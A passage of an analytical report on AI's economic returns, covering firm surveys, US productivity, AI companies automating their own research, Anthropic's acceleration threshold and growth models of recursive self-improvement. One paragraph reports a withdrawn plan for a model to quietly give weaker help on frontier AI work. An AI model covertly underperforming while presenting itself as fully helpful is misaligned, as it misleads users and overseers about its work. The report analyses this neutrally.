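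Executives in the four countries expected much larger effects over the next three years, with productivity rising 1.4% and employment falling 0.7%. Such forecasts can prove too high. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that the share of respondents reporting that AI had shrunk their workforce was about half the share who had predicted it a year earlier.

Reported gains are growing, though. *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026) describes the Bank of England's November 2026 report, in which British firms put AI's contribution to productivity at about 0.5% over three years, up from below 0.3% in the earlier survey of the same panel.

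Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) got a far higher figure from another survey of American executives, with 734 respondents. Their *AI Survey Appendix* gives a mean productivity gain from AI of 1.8% in 2025 alone, with 3.0% expected in 2026. The samples differ, but the form of the answers may matter too. A survey that asks executives to choose a band will miss much of the benefit if a few firms gain a great deal. Suppose five firms in a hundred gain 30% and the rest gain nothing. The mean is 1.5% if executives can enter any number, but less than 0.4% if they choose a band and the researchers count every large gain as 7.5%.

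Comparing firms' results with their use of AI avoids relying on executives' estimates, but it doesn't show whether AI caused the results. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that higher AI adoption went with higher labour productivity in European data. Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms were more likely to use AI, so some of that link probably comes from productivity leading to AI use.

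### AI in general and agents in particular

The measured share of businesses using AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. The Census Bureau used to ask whether a business used AI in producing goods or services. In November 2025 it began asking about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026), and the share jumped from about 10% to 18%. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put it at 17–20% between December and early May. The latest figure, for the second quarter of 2026, is just over 21%, according to TechInformed.

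Larger firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI employed 32% of workers.

Few of these surveys ask about agents. The list in Yotzov and colleagues' survey included text generation, machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles, but not agents. A firm counts as an AI user whether its staff occasionally ask a chatbot to improve an email or it has handed its customer service to an agent. Two surveys of larger companies did ask about agents. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) published McKinsey's survey in August in *The state of AI in 2026*. The consulting firm Bain ran the other, which The Decoder summarises in *Bain study finds companies miss AI savings targets*.

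| Survey | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, early 2026 | AI in any business function | 17–20% of US firms |
| Yotzov and colleagues, November 2025 | Any technology on the list | 78% of US firms |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, 2026 | Scaling AI agents | 40% of organisations with revenue above $1bn |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, 2026 | Scaling AI agents | 22% of smaller organisations |
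| The Decoder, on Bain's 2026 survey | Running fully autonomous agents | 7% of companies |

The 40% was up from 27% a year earlier, while the figure for smaller organisations was unchanged. About two in ten organisations were scaling coding agents.

Even where people use AI, they often don't use it much. The executives in the four-country survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American workers and found that in most occupations and tasks where people used generative AI, fewer than half of the workers did so.

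Gains in individual productivity also don't always improve a company's results. Eight in ten of McKinsey's respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. In a July survey reported by CIO Dive, more than two thirds of top executives said agents had affected employee productivity more than they expected. But only 23% of companies saw value from their AI investments that they could report to a board, down from 32% earlier in the year. None of these surveys isolates what agents added to a firm's output.

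### Missed savings targets and the "95%" claim

Bain's survey, completed in April 2026, covered 951 companies in nine sectors, each with more than $100 million in revenue, according to Carrier Management (2026). Almost 40% of companies that measured their savings had cut costs by less than 10%, although the most common target was 11–20%. Another 43% had saved more than 10%, including 14% that had saved more than 21%.

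A company can miss its target and still gain money overall, since an 8% saving may be worth more than the software cost. The survey also included older kinds of automation, such as software that copies data between forms, so its results aren't specific to agents.

In Bain's *Your AI Budget Is Growing. Your Returns Aren't. Here's Why*, 44% of companies planned to pay for generative AI and agents with savings from earlier automation. If those savings fall short, these companies will need to find the money elsewhere. Nine in ten companies still intended to spend more on AI.

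These results are much better than those in *The GenAI Divide*, an August 2025 report by MIT's Project NANDA, whose claim that 95% of corporate AI pilots had brought no return was widely repeated. The report drew on interviews at 52 organisations, answers from 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and a review of more than 300 public AI projects. The sample wasn't random, and the report judged success partly from interviewees' own accounts.

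The headline also used the wrong denominator. In the report, 20% of organisations had piloted a specialised AI tool and 5% had successfully put one into use, so one in four of those that ran a pilot succeeded. The 5% excluded ordinary chatbots, which many more organisations had adopted.

Bain's *AI Moves from Pilots to Production* found companies using AI at scale and getting business results, though Bain sells advice on how to do this. The 95% figure is now out of date, but the weaker claim that most companies can't yet show their board a financial return still fits the July survey. The 89% of firms reporting no impact in the four-country survey includes firms that don't use AI, so it isn't a failure rate for pilots either. A pilot that saved one department $50,000 also wouldn't noticeably change a large firm's sales per employee.

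### US output and productivity

AI can raise a country's output in two ways. Building data centres is itself economic activity, and workers who use AI may produce more, though the second effect is harder to find.

Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that the US is spending about $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment inside them, roughly 2.5% of GDP. He used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate the economy without the boom, and concluded that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026.

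The effect is small mainly because the US imports most of the equipment. GDP measures domestic production, so statisticians add investment and subtract imports. A $100,000 imported server adds $100,000 to both, leaving GDP unchanged. Spending had exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, and Furman assumed that imports supplied 75% of that excess, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP for American producers. Extra spending by people who earned that money raises the total a little, while higher interest rates discourage other investment.

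The rise in share prices that accompanied the buildout made households richer and more willing to spend. Including that effect brings the total to about 0.6%. Furman warns in *What If?* that the Fed's model tends to produce small responses, partly because of its assumptions, so the true effects could be larger. But trade data suggest that the import share may be above 75%, which would make the buildout's contribution smaller.

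None of this measures what AI adds to its users' work. Furman thinks a small productivity gain has begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In July he had told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019 (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). US labour productivity (output per hour worked) grew by an average of 2.1% a year over that period, about 14% in all, so AI would account for a very small part of the increase.

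Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They expect AI to have large effects eventually, but attribute the recent pickup in productivity mostly to causes that came before generative AI spread.

Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who studies how new technologies affect productivity, offers the best-known contrary reading. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported in February that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was moving into a "harvest phase", when earlier investment in AI starts to pay off. The economist Alex Imas explains in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that he had seen no sign of AI in the national figures until a large upward revision in early 2026.

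The timing fits, but labour productivity can also rise because workers have more equipment. Economists try to remove that effect with total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Yicai that total factor productivity hadn't driven the growth of 2024 and 2025, and that it had turned negative in 2026 as labour productivity slowed.

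The executive surveys are inconclusive. A gain of less than 0.3% over three years is about 0.1 percentage points a year, far too little to double productivity growth. The 1.8% gain that Baslandze and colleagues' respondents reported for 2025 would be enough only if large firms, which produce most of the output, gained as much as the average firm in the sample. Brynjolfsson may be right that growth has picked up, but the evidence that AI caused most of the increase is still weak.

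### Why revenue can soar while productivity barely moves

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier. Several explanations could reconcile this growth with the national figures, and more than one may be true.

Anthropic's revenue is small relative to the US economy. Furman's figures imply a US GDP of about $33.6 trillion. Anthropic's revenue for the year to September, including sales abroad, was about $35 billion, or 0.1% of that. At the third quarter's pace it would be $68 billion a year, or 0.2%. If every customer were American and got $2.60 of output for each dollar spent, which is the estimate before other costs for the company with the doubling target, the gain at that pace would be $176 billion. That is about 0.5% of GDP, or roughly three months of ordinary productivity growth.

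A business's spending on AI doesn't raise GDP by itself. If a bank pays $1 million for tokens and its output stays the same, the AI company has produced $1 million more, but the bank's contribution to GDP falls by the same amount because it used more purchased services. GDP rises only when the bank uses the tokens to produce more, or frees staff who produce something elsewhere.

If scale is the main explanation, gains should grow with spending and appear first in the industries that use AI most. The British evidence is mixed. Information and communications firms reported a gain of 0.8% in the four-country survey, well above the average, but Heaton notes that the sector best placed to benefit showed no unusual gain in the Bank of England's data.

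Adoption costs may also come before the benefits. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues called this pattern the productivity J-curve, and Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, applies it to AI. Suppose a firm with 100 staff and $20 million of output has five people spend a year redesigning its work around agents, and output drops to $19 million. Measured productivity falls by 5%, because the statistics include the five people's hours but not the new way of working they created. If output later rises to $22 million, the firm appears to have improved suddenly.

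Furman told Yicai that some firms were in this dip, that most hadn't really adopted AI, and that perhaps 10% had worked out how to make large gains. Baslandze and colleagues likewise think delayed revenue explains why the gains executives describe are hard to find in measured productivity. But the median firm in their sample planned to spend only $35,000 on AI in 2026, and most firms mainly bought subscriptions. Such a firm is probably not paying for a costly reorganisation, so the J-curve is more convincing for heavy adopters than for the typical firm. Following the same firms for several years would test the J-curve. If it holds, early adopters should first fall behind similar firms and later overtake them.

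The statistics may miss some real gains. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with coding agents. If a company builds for $10,000 what it would have bought for $100,000, recorded investment can fall, because statisticians generally value in-house software at its production cost. Employees may also finish sooner and take a break, which benefits them but doesn't raise output. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* raises this problem with estimates based on time saved. Detailed records of working time, service quality and what in-house software replaces would help to measure these gains.

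Companies may be wasting some of the money they spend on AI agents. Customers have complained about their bills, and Bain found that companies plan to spend more after missing their targets, so rising sales don't prove rising value. But waste is unlikely to explain most of the revenue if customers keep increasing their spending after several renewals. A company could test for waste by randomly giving some teams smaller token budgets and checking whether their output falls.

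In July, the Federal Reserve (2026) proposed watching public data for signs that AI's effects were spreading from investment to jobs and productivity. Those data will show when national employment or productivity changes, but the Census Bureau's main question records only whether a firm uses AI. To find out why employment or productivity changed, researchers would need to link each firm's spending on agents to its output, prices and hours worked over several years.

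## Evidence from inside AI companies: returns from automating AI research

AI developers are among the heaviest users of their own agents. This use brings in no revenue, so outsiders must judge its returns from what the companies choose to disclose, mostly counts of code and agent activity, and from one outside group's review of Anthropic's internal data.

### What the companies disclose

Anthropic published its fullest account, *When AI builds itself*, in June 2026. It reports that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic called the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

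Results on fixed tasks are easier to interpret. Anthropic gives each new model code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without breaking anything. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so these results don't mean real training runs could go 52 times faster.

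Anthropic also had a team of agents work on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of compute and 800 hours of working time, roughly ten times what two people work in a week. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

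Choosing what to do next is harder for Claude. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude what it would have done instead. A separate Claude judge, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, the judge would prefer Claude's suggestion about 42% of the time.

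OpenAI aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached this goal and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of agent time a day at the prices customers pay, and the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. The median had been $14 in late March, according to the investor Tunguz.

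OpenAI also reported 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every day of human work, where an agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of research output, but an agent that spends eight hours failing to fix a bug adds one agent-workday without producing any output.

Other OpenAI figures measure research more directly. The number of experiments per researcher who ran any reached a record in August, although the company also had much more compute than in 2025. Agents' success rate rose between January and July, but more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning.

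### From lines of code to research progress

Eight times as much code could mean a great deal of extra research or very little. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much, though some colleagues there disagree with the approach. Kwa's simplest model divides a researcher's work into code and everything else, such as reading, thinking and discussing results. If coding used to take up a share *β* of working time, the amount of code rises by a factor *M*, and AI doesn't help with anything else, then research output per person rises by a factor of

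*M*^*β*

With *β* at one half and *M* at 8, that is √8, or about 2.8.

This model assumes that extra code can make up moderately well for a shortage of other work, but changing that assumption hardly affects the result. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would shift their time away from coding, so AI would have to make them about 23 times as fast at coding for them to produce eight times as much code. They would spend just 17% of their time on code, and their overall output would have risen 2.75-fold. If code is a good substitute, they would spend 83% of their time coding, at nearly five times the old speed, and their overall output would have risen 2.9-fold. Anthropic could find out which case is closer to the truth by checking how its researchers spend their time.

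The weak point of Kwa's model is the assumption that people write extra code only when it is worth their time. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 in ordinary software work, which is lower than anything Kwa considers plausible for AI research. With a value that low, the model would need AI to make coding more than a hundred times faster to explain the eightfold rise in code. Either research at Anthropic differs a lot from ordinary software development, or much of the extra code is barely useful. Kwa gives examples of barely useful code from METR, including a tool that draws a diagram of every dependency between the tasks in a project.

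AI may also write longer code for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by the central estimate of 1.83 cuts the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold, though Kwa calls that estimate "sketchy" and the tools have changed since the trial.

Even a large rise in each researcher's output speeds up research by less, because experiments also need chips. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to

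*L*^0.55 × *K*^0.45

where *L* is effective labour and *K* is compute. Holding compute fixed gives these results.

| Increase in | Counting all the code | Allowing for longer code |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8.0× | 4.4× |
| Output per researcher | 2.8× | 2.1× |
| Pace of research | 1.8× | 1.5× |

Doubling the pace of research without more chips would require each researcher's output to rise about 3.5-fold. Kwa's best guess for the rise in output is about 2.5-fold, after allowing for AI helping more with unimportant code.

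Staff give higher estimates. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate such gains. When METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, it also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as negative, and it recommended a bigger sample and more detailed answer options.

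### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company plans to take as models become more capable, includes a formal test for whether AI is greatly speeding up the company's progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet the test's threshold. Either a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would at the baseline rate.

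Anthropic measures the doubling against the pace of progress it would expect without significant help from AI, and also against the fastest sustained pace it has seen without that help. AI must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A company that doubled its pace just by buying more chips wouldn't meet the threshold. Doubling each researcher's output wouldn't be enough either, because by Greenblatt's formula that would speed up research by only about 46%.

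Anthropic revised its statements about the threshold twice in just over two weeks. Its original prospectus, on October 26, warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". These last two statements can both be true because the announcement is partly a forecast.

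A company could miss an acceleration. Suppose agents double the pace of research in January, the first model to benefit comes out in June, and the company needs two more models to be sure the first wasn't a lucky jump. It might not be confident until the following year. Using forecasts avoids this delay but makes the claim harder to check, and Anthropic hasn't published how much acceleration it expects or from which models.

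The best independent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how researchers analyse the benchmarks,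 and is 1.4 when the data include other developers' models.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. That is within the range in the table above, which is based on counts of code rather than benchmarks. The agreement is encouraging but could easily be luck, because the ranges are wide and Anthropic's use of agents grew a lot between the spring and October.

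Anthropic's scores could have risen faster for other reasons. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that the company's earlier jump in benchmark scores might have come from catching up with rivals or from an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which would fit a much larger model. METR later ruled out training compute as the explanation for the acceleration it measured, but was less sure about catching up. Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do.

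These results also provide little evidence about work that is hard to grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's view that AI couldn't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, but whether the loop can sustain itself depends on how hard it becomes to find new improvements.

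### Reasons to exaggerate and to understate

A company raising money benefits if investors think its models are helping to build better ones. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, pointed out that the June essay came out as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. The essay's 80% and eightfold figures are weak evidence for the value of Claude Code, because Anthropic's engineers pay nothing for the tool and have good reason to use their employer's product. PitchBook's analysts nonetheless cited the figures as strong evidence of its value.

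But Anthropic has also understated its acceleration. In its public risk report in August, it put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and it thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the mid-July models might already have crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

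Now that Anthropic has announced that it has met the threshold, its policy plans call for recording critical development work and monitoring both employees and AI systems for signs of misconduct. Regulators may also take an interest. These burdens make it less likely that the announcement was only a sales pitch. METR's estimate is more useful evidence for an investor, since METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free tokens. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

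### Why Anthropic wants the loop

Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't automate its research. On that reading, part of the return from automating research comes from not falling behind. If both Anthropic and OpenAI double their pace, neither gains a lead, and customers get most of the benefit.

Anthropic gave investors a more specific argument in a video for its share sale. Willison (2026) transcribed the part in which co-founder Tom Brown explains "compute multipliers", discoveries that let a company do more with the same chips. With a 4-fold multiplier, the company can train a model that used to take 100 units of compute with only 25, or use all 100 to train a model that would have taken 400. Brown expects Claude to eventually find such multipliers by itself.

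Developers spend so much on compute that using it slightly more effectively can be worth more than a large saving in labour. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and more than half of that went to research. A discovery that made this research compute 10% more effective would have been worth at least $445 million over those six months, enough to pay 445 researchers $1 million each for a year.

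Google has reported a small multiplier of this kind. In May 2025 its AI lab, Google DeepMind, announced that AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests algorithms, had made one important part of the training code for its Gemini models 23% faster. This shortened Gemini's training by 1%. These figures imply that this part took up only about 5% of the training time, so speeding it up further could not have saved more than that. Still, 1% of the cost of training a frontier model would pay for a lot of agent time.

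Brown's other example was adapting Claude to run on AMD chips, which Anthropic began using in 2026. Adapting Claude to a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months, but Mythos did it in three days with almost no human help. If 30 engineers at $500,000 a year would have needed three months, Anthropic saved $3.75 million in pay. Getting the chips into use three months earlier could be worth much more during a shortage. But Anthropic had already adapted Claude to three other families of chips, so the fourth would probably have been easier even without AI.

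A multiplier is worth more to the company that discovers it if rivals don't have it. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that its Fable 5 model would quietly give less effective help with frontier AI development, which it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic said the aim was to avoid accelerating less responsible developers, but Willison objected to a hidden restriction on research that might conflict with Anthropic's own goals. The company backed down after researchers protested. Whatever the motive, the policy would have let Anthropic's staff keep a benefit that paying customers didn't get.

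### What in-house use costs

Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, reports from Anthropic's prospectus that the list-price value of the company's own Claude use grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April, it exceeded the month's personnel expense for the first time, and this comparison is the most quoted figure on in-house use.

Anthropic was not spending more on Claude than on people, despite this comparison. The comparison values Claude's tokens at list price, which is far above what serving them costs, and its personnel figure leaves out pay in shares, which is a large part of what AI researchers earn.

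The growth figure helps show how far list price exceeds cost. A 250-fold rise over eight months is about a doubling every month, so if growth was steady, September's use was about 32 times April's. If Anthropic's cash payroll in April was at least $100 million, which seems likely for a company that spent about $8 billion on things other than compute in the first half of the year, then in-house use in September was worth at least $3.2 billion at list price. That is nearly as much as Anthropic's average monthly compute bill in the third quarter, $3.3 billion, which also covered serving customers and training runs. Serving customers cost an average of 15 cents per dollar in the first half, and at that rate September's in-house use would have cost about $480 million.

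When the company is turning customers away, the right cost for the tokens it uses itself is the price customers would have paid for them. When chips would otherwise sit idle, the right cost is only the cost of serving the tokens. It is even lower if the company has already committed to paying for the chips, because the only extra expense may be electricity.

OpenAI's figures show how much this matters. Suppose a researcher costs $4,000 per working day, about $1 million a year, and OpenAI's serving costs are also 15% of list price. The last two rows of this table show how much the researcher's output would have to rise to cover the cost of the agents, if that output is valued at the researcher's pay.

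| Per researcher per day | Median user | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Agent use at list price | $600 | $7,000 |
| Cost with idle chips | $90 | $1,050 |
| Cost if it displaces a sale | $600 | $7,000 |
| Break-even rise in output, idle chips | 2% | 26% |
| Break-even rise in output, displaced sale | 15% | 175% |

If agents raise output by anything close to Kwa's estimate, they pay for themselves in either case for the median user. This is less clear for the heaviest users. Raising output 2.5-fold is a gain of 150%, which easily justifies spending $1,050 a day but not quite $7,000. The heaviest users may gain more than average, which could be why they use agents so much, and a good researcher is probably worth more to OpenAI than their pay. But someone running many agents at once also has less time to check each one's work.

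A company short of chips can also rent more. If short-term capacity costs twice the normal price, serving a dollar's worth of tokens costs about 30 cents, so renting extra chips is better than turning away a customer who would pay the full dollar. The median researcher's use would then cost $180 a day, much closer to the idle-chip figure than to the list price. Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter suggests that it could often rent more chips, though the expense helped push it into an operating loss. Outsiders can't work out the exact figure. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the company doesn't disclose how much it pays each of its cloud suppliers.

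In-house agents can also use chips that other research needs. In August, after signs that its new model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run it. OpenAI reported that the compute they used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% within a week, but that other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. Its researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting. When a developer is in that position, running an agent delays other experiments, and list prices don't measure the value of the best experiment delayed.

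## Economic models: automating research compared with automating other work

An AI company can sell an agent's time to a bank or use it to develop its next model. Anthropic puts more of its compute into research and development than into serving customers, so it must expect research to pay off later. Economic models show what would have to be true for research to be the better use, though they can't measure the payoff in advance.

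### The case for ordinary jobs

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that most of AI's economic value will come from doing ordinary work. They start by working out how much of the growth in US labour productivity, about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, came from research.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 percentage points of annual growth to research that private firms paid for. Public research makes up only a quarter of research spending, but its benefits probably spread further. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that it produces a quarter of total factor productivity growth, which was 0.8 points a year, so public research would add another 0.2 points.

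| Source of US labour productivity growth | Points a year |
|---|---|
| Private research | 0.2 |
| Public research | 0.2 |
| Better management, learning on the job and similar gains | 0.4 |
| Mostly more equipment per worker | 1.1 |
| Total | 1.9 |

Research therefore accounts for 0.4 of the 1.9 points, about a fifth. The US invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private research, roughly in proportion to what each adds to growth.

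Labour affects output much more than research does. Its output elasticity is about 0.6, meaning that 10% more labour raises output by about 6%. Erdil and Barnett think the elasticity for research is about a fifth of that, so 10% more research would eventually raise output by about 1.2%. Even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, which they doubt, its elasticity would be only about 0.3.

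These figures are better at showing where most of the value lies than where the next agent would add most. The US spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so enough AI workers to expand research labour by 10% would expand the whole workforce by only 0.5%. If researchers account for half of research's effect on output and equipment for the other half, using these workers in research would raise output by 0.6%. Spreading them across the whole workforce would raise it by 0.3%. The next agent could therefore be worth twice as much to society in research, although the rest of the economy has far more work for agents to do.

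Erdil and Barnett also argue that research jobs are hard to automate fully. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks. The others involved work such as preparing tissue samples and directing studies. An AI system that could do all of this could also do most other jobs, which pay far more in total.

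This argument is weaker for AI research, which people do mostly at a computer and can often check with software. The essay also said AI needed to be able to operate computer programs and complete long projects, and agents have since improved a lot at both. But the broader claim has other support from Trammell and Korinek, who review several strands of growth theory and conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself. Automating research would speed up the change, but might not be enough without automated production.

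### When research produces more researchers

AI research might produce more researchers, which past research rarely did. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider an AI system that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. They argue that the company could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Better software would then let the same chips run even more automated researchers. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so further progress takes more work.

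A standard equation from growth economics includes both effects:

d*A*/d*t* = *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

*A* is software efficiency, which doubles when a given capability takes half as much compute. *R* is research effort. *λ* measures how strongly extra effort speeds up discovery, and *β* measures how much harder software becomes to improve as *A* rises.

With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive *β*, percentage growth in *A* slows down over time. But if AI does all the research, doubling *A* lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* and dividing by *A* gives

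growth rate of *A* = *A*^(*λ*−*β*)

Progress accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*, and each doubling takes 2^(*β*−*λ*) times as long as the one before. The table sets *β* at 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| | *λ* = 1.2 | *λ* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.87 | 1.23 |
| Time taken by the tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 6.5 years |
| Time for all ten doublings | 5.8 years | 30 years |

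With *λ* at 1.2, the equation gives infinite efficiency after 7.7 years, which is impossible, so the acceleration would have to end before then. A *λ* above 1 is optimistic, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. But efficiency can accelerate even with *λ* below 1. With *λ* at 0.7 and *β* at 0.5, each doubling again takes 0.87 times as long as the last.

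Researchers can estimate the ratio *λ*/*β* to find out which case applies. When software improves at a steady rate, this ratio equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson concluded that the ratio was probably above 1. In image recognition, for example, software efficiency rose 18-fold between 2012 and 2017.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) put the ratio for language models at about 1, on the border. They assume that software efficiency triples every year and that research effort does too, because staff and chips have both grown at about that rate. Other estimates they collected would give different ratios.

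| Yearly gain in software efficiency | *λ*/*β* if effort triples |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (pre-training, at frontier scale) | 0.83 |
| 3-fold (pre-training) | 1.00 |
| 3.5-fold (all of training) | 1.14 |
| 10-fold (all of training) | 2.10 |

### Partial automation and the revenue loop

Agents don't yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also calculated how useful agents would have to be for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If *λ*/*β* is 1, those 4.5 points have to roughly double research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point.

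Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code. If Anthropic's researchers went from no benefit to the fourfold gain they reported in a survey, each point added about 9%. If the gain was 2.5-fold, as Kwa estimates, each point would have added about 6%. Both figures are well below 15%, though Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point is rising.

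The threshold is very uncertain. If software efficiency is improving 10-fold a year, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the fourfold figure would put Anthropic above it. But research effort may have grown faster than threefold, which would push the threshold back up. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before doesn't establish whether Anthropic is above the threshold, because AI can make research faster without causing it to keep accelerating.

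Selling agents could also help sustain the acceleration, because the revenue pays for more chips and data. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress accelerates if the strengths of the research and revenue loops add up to more than 1. At 9% per point, the research loop has a strength of about 0.6, so the revenue loops would have to add more than about 0.4. Nobody has measured the revenue loops well enough to know whether they do, and much of the money AI companies spend comes from investors rather than revenue.

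*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of loop in a model of the whole economy. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity, meaning infinite growth in the model, within six years. Bottlenecks didn't prevent this as long as automation spread fast enough.

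Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates the chance that three feedback loops could sustain acceleration: about 50% for software improvements alone, about 65% for improvements in chip technology, and about 80% for producing more chips. These figures are judgements, but the loop with the highest odds relies on factories and construction, which are part of the broad automation that Erdil and Barnett have in mind.

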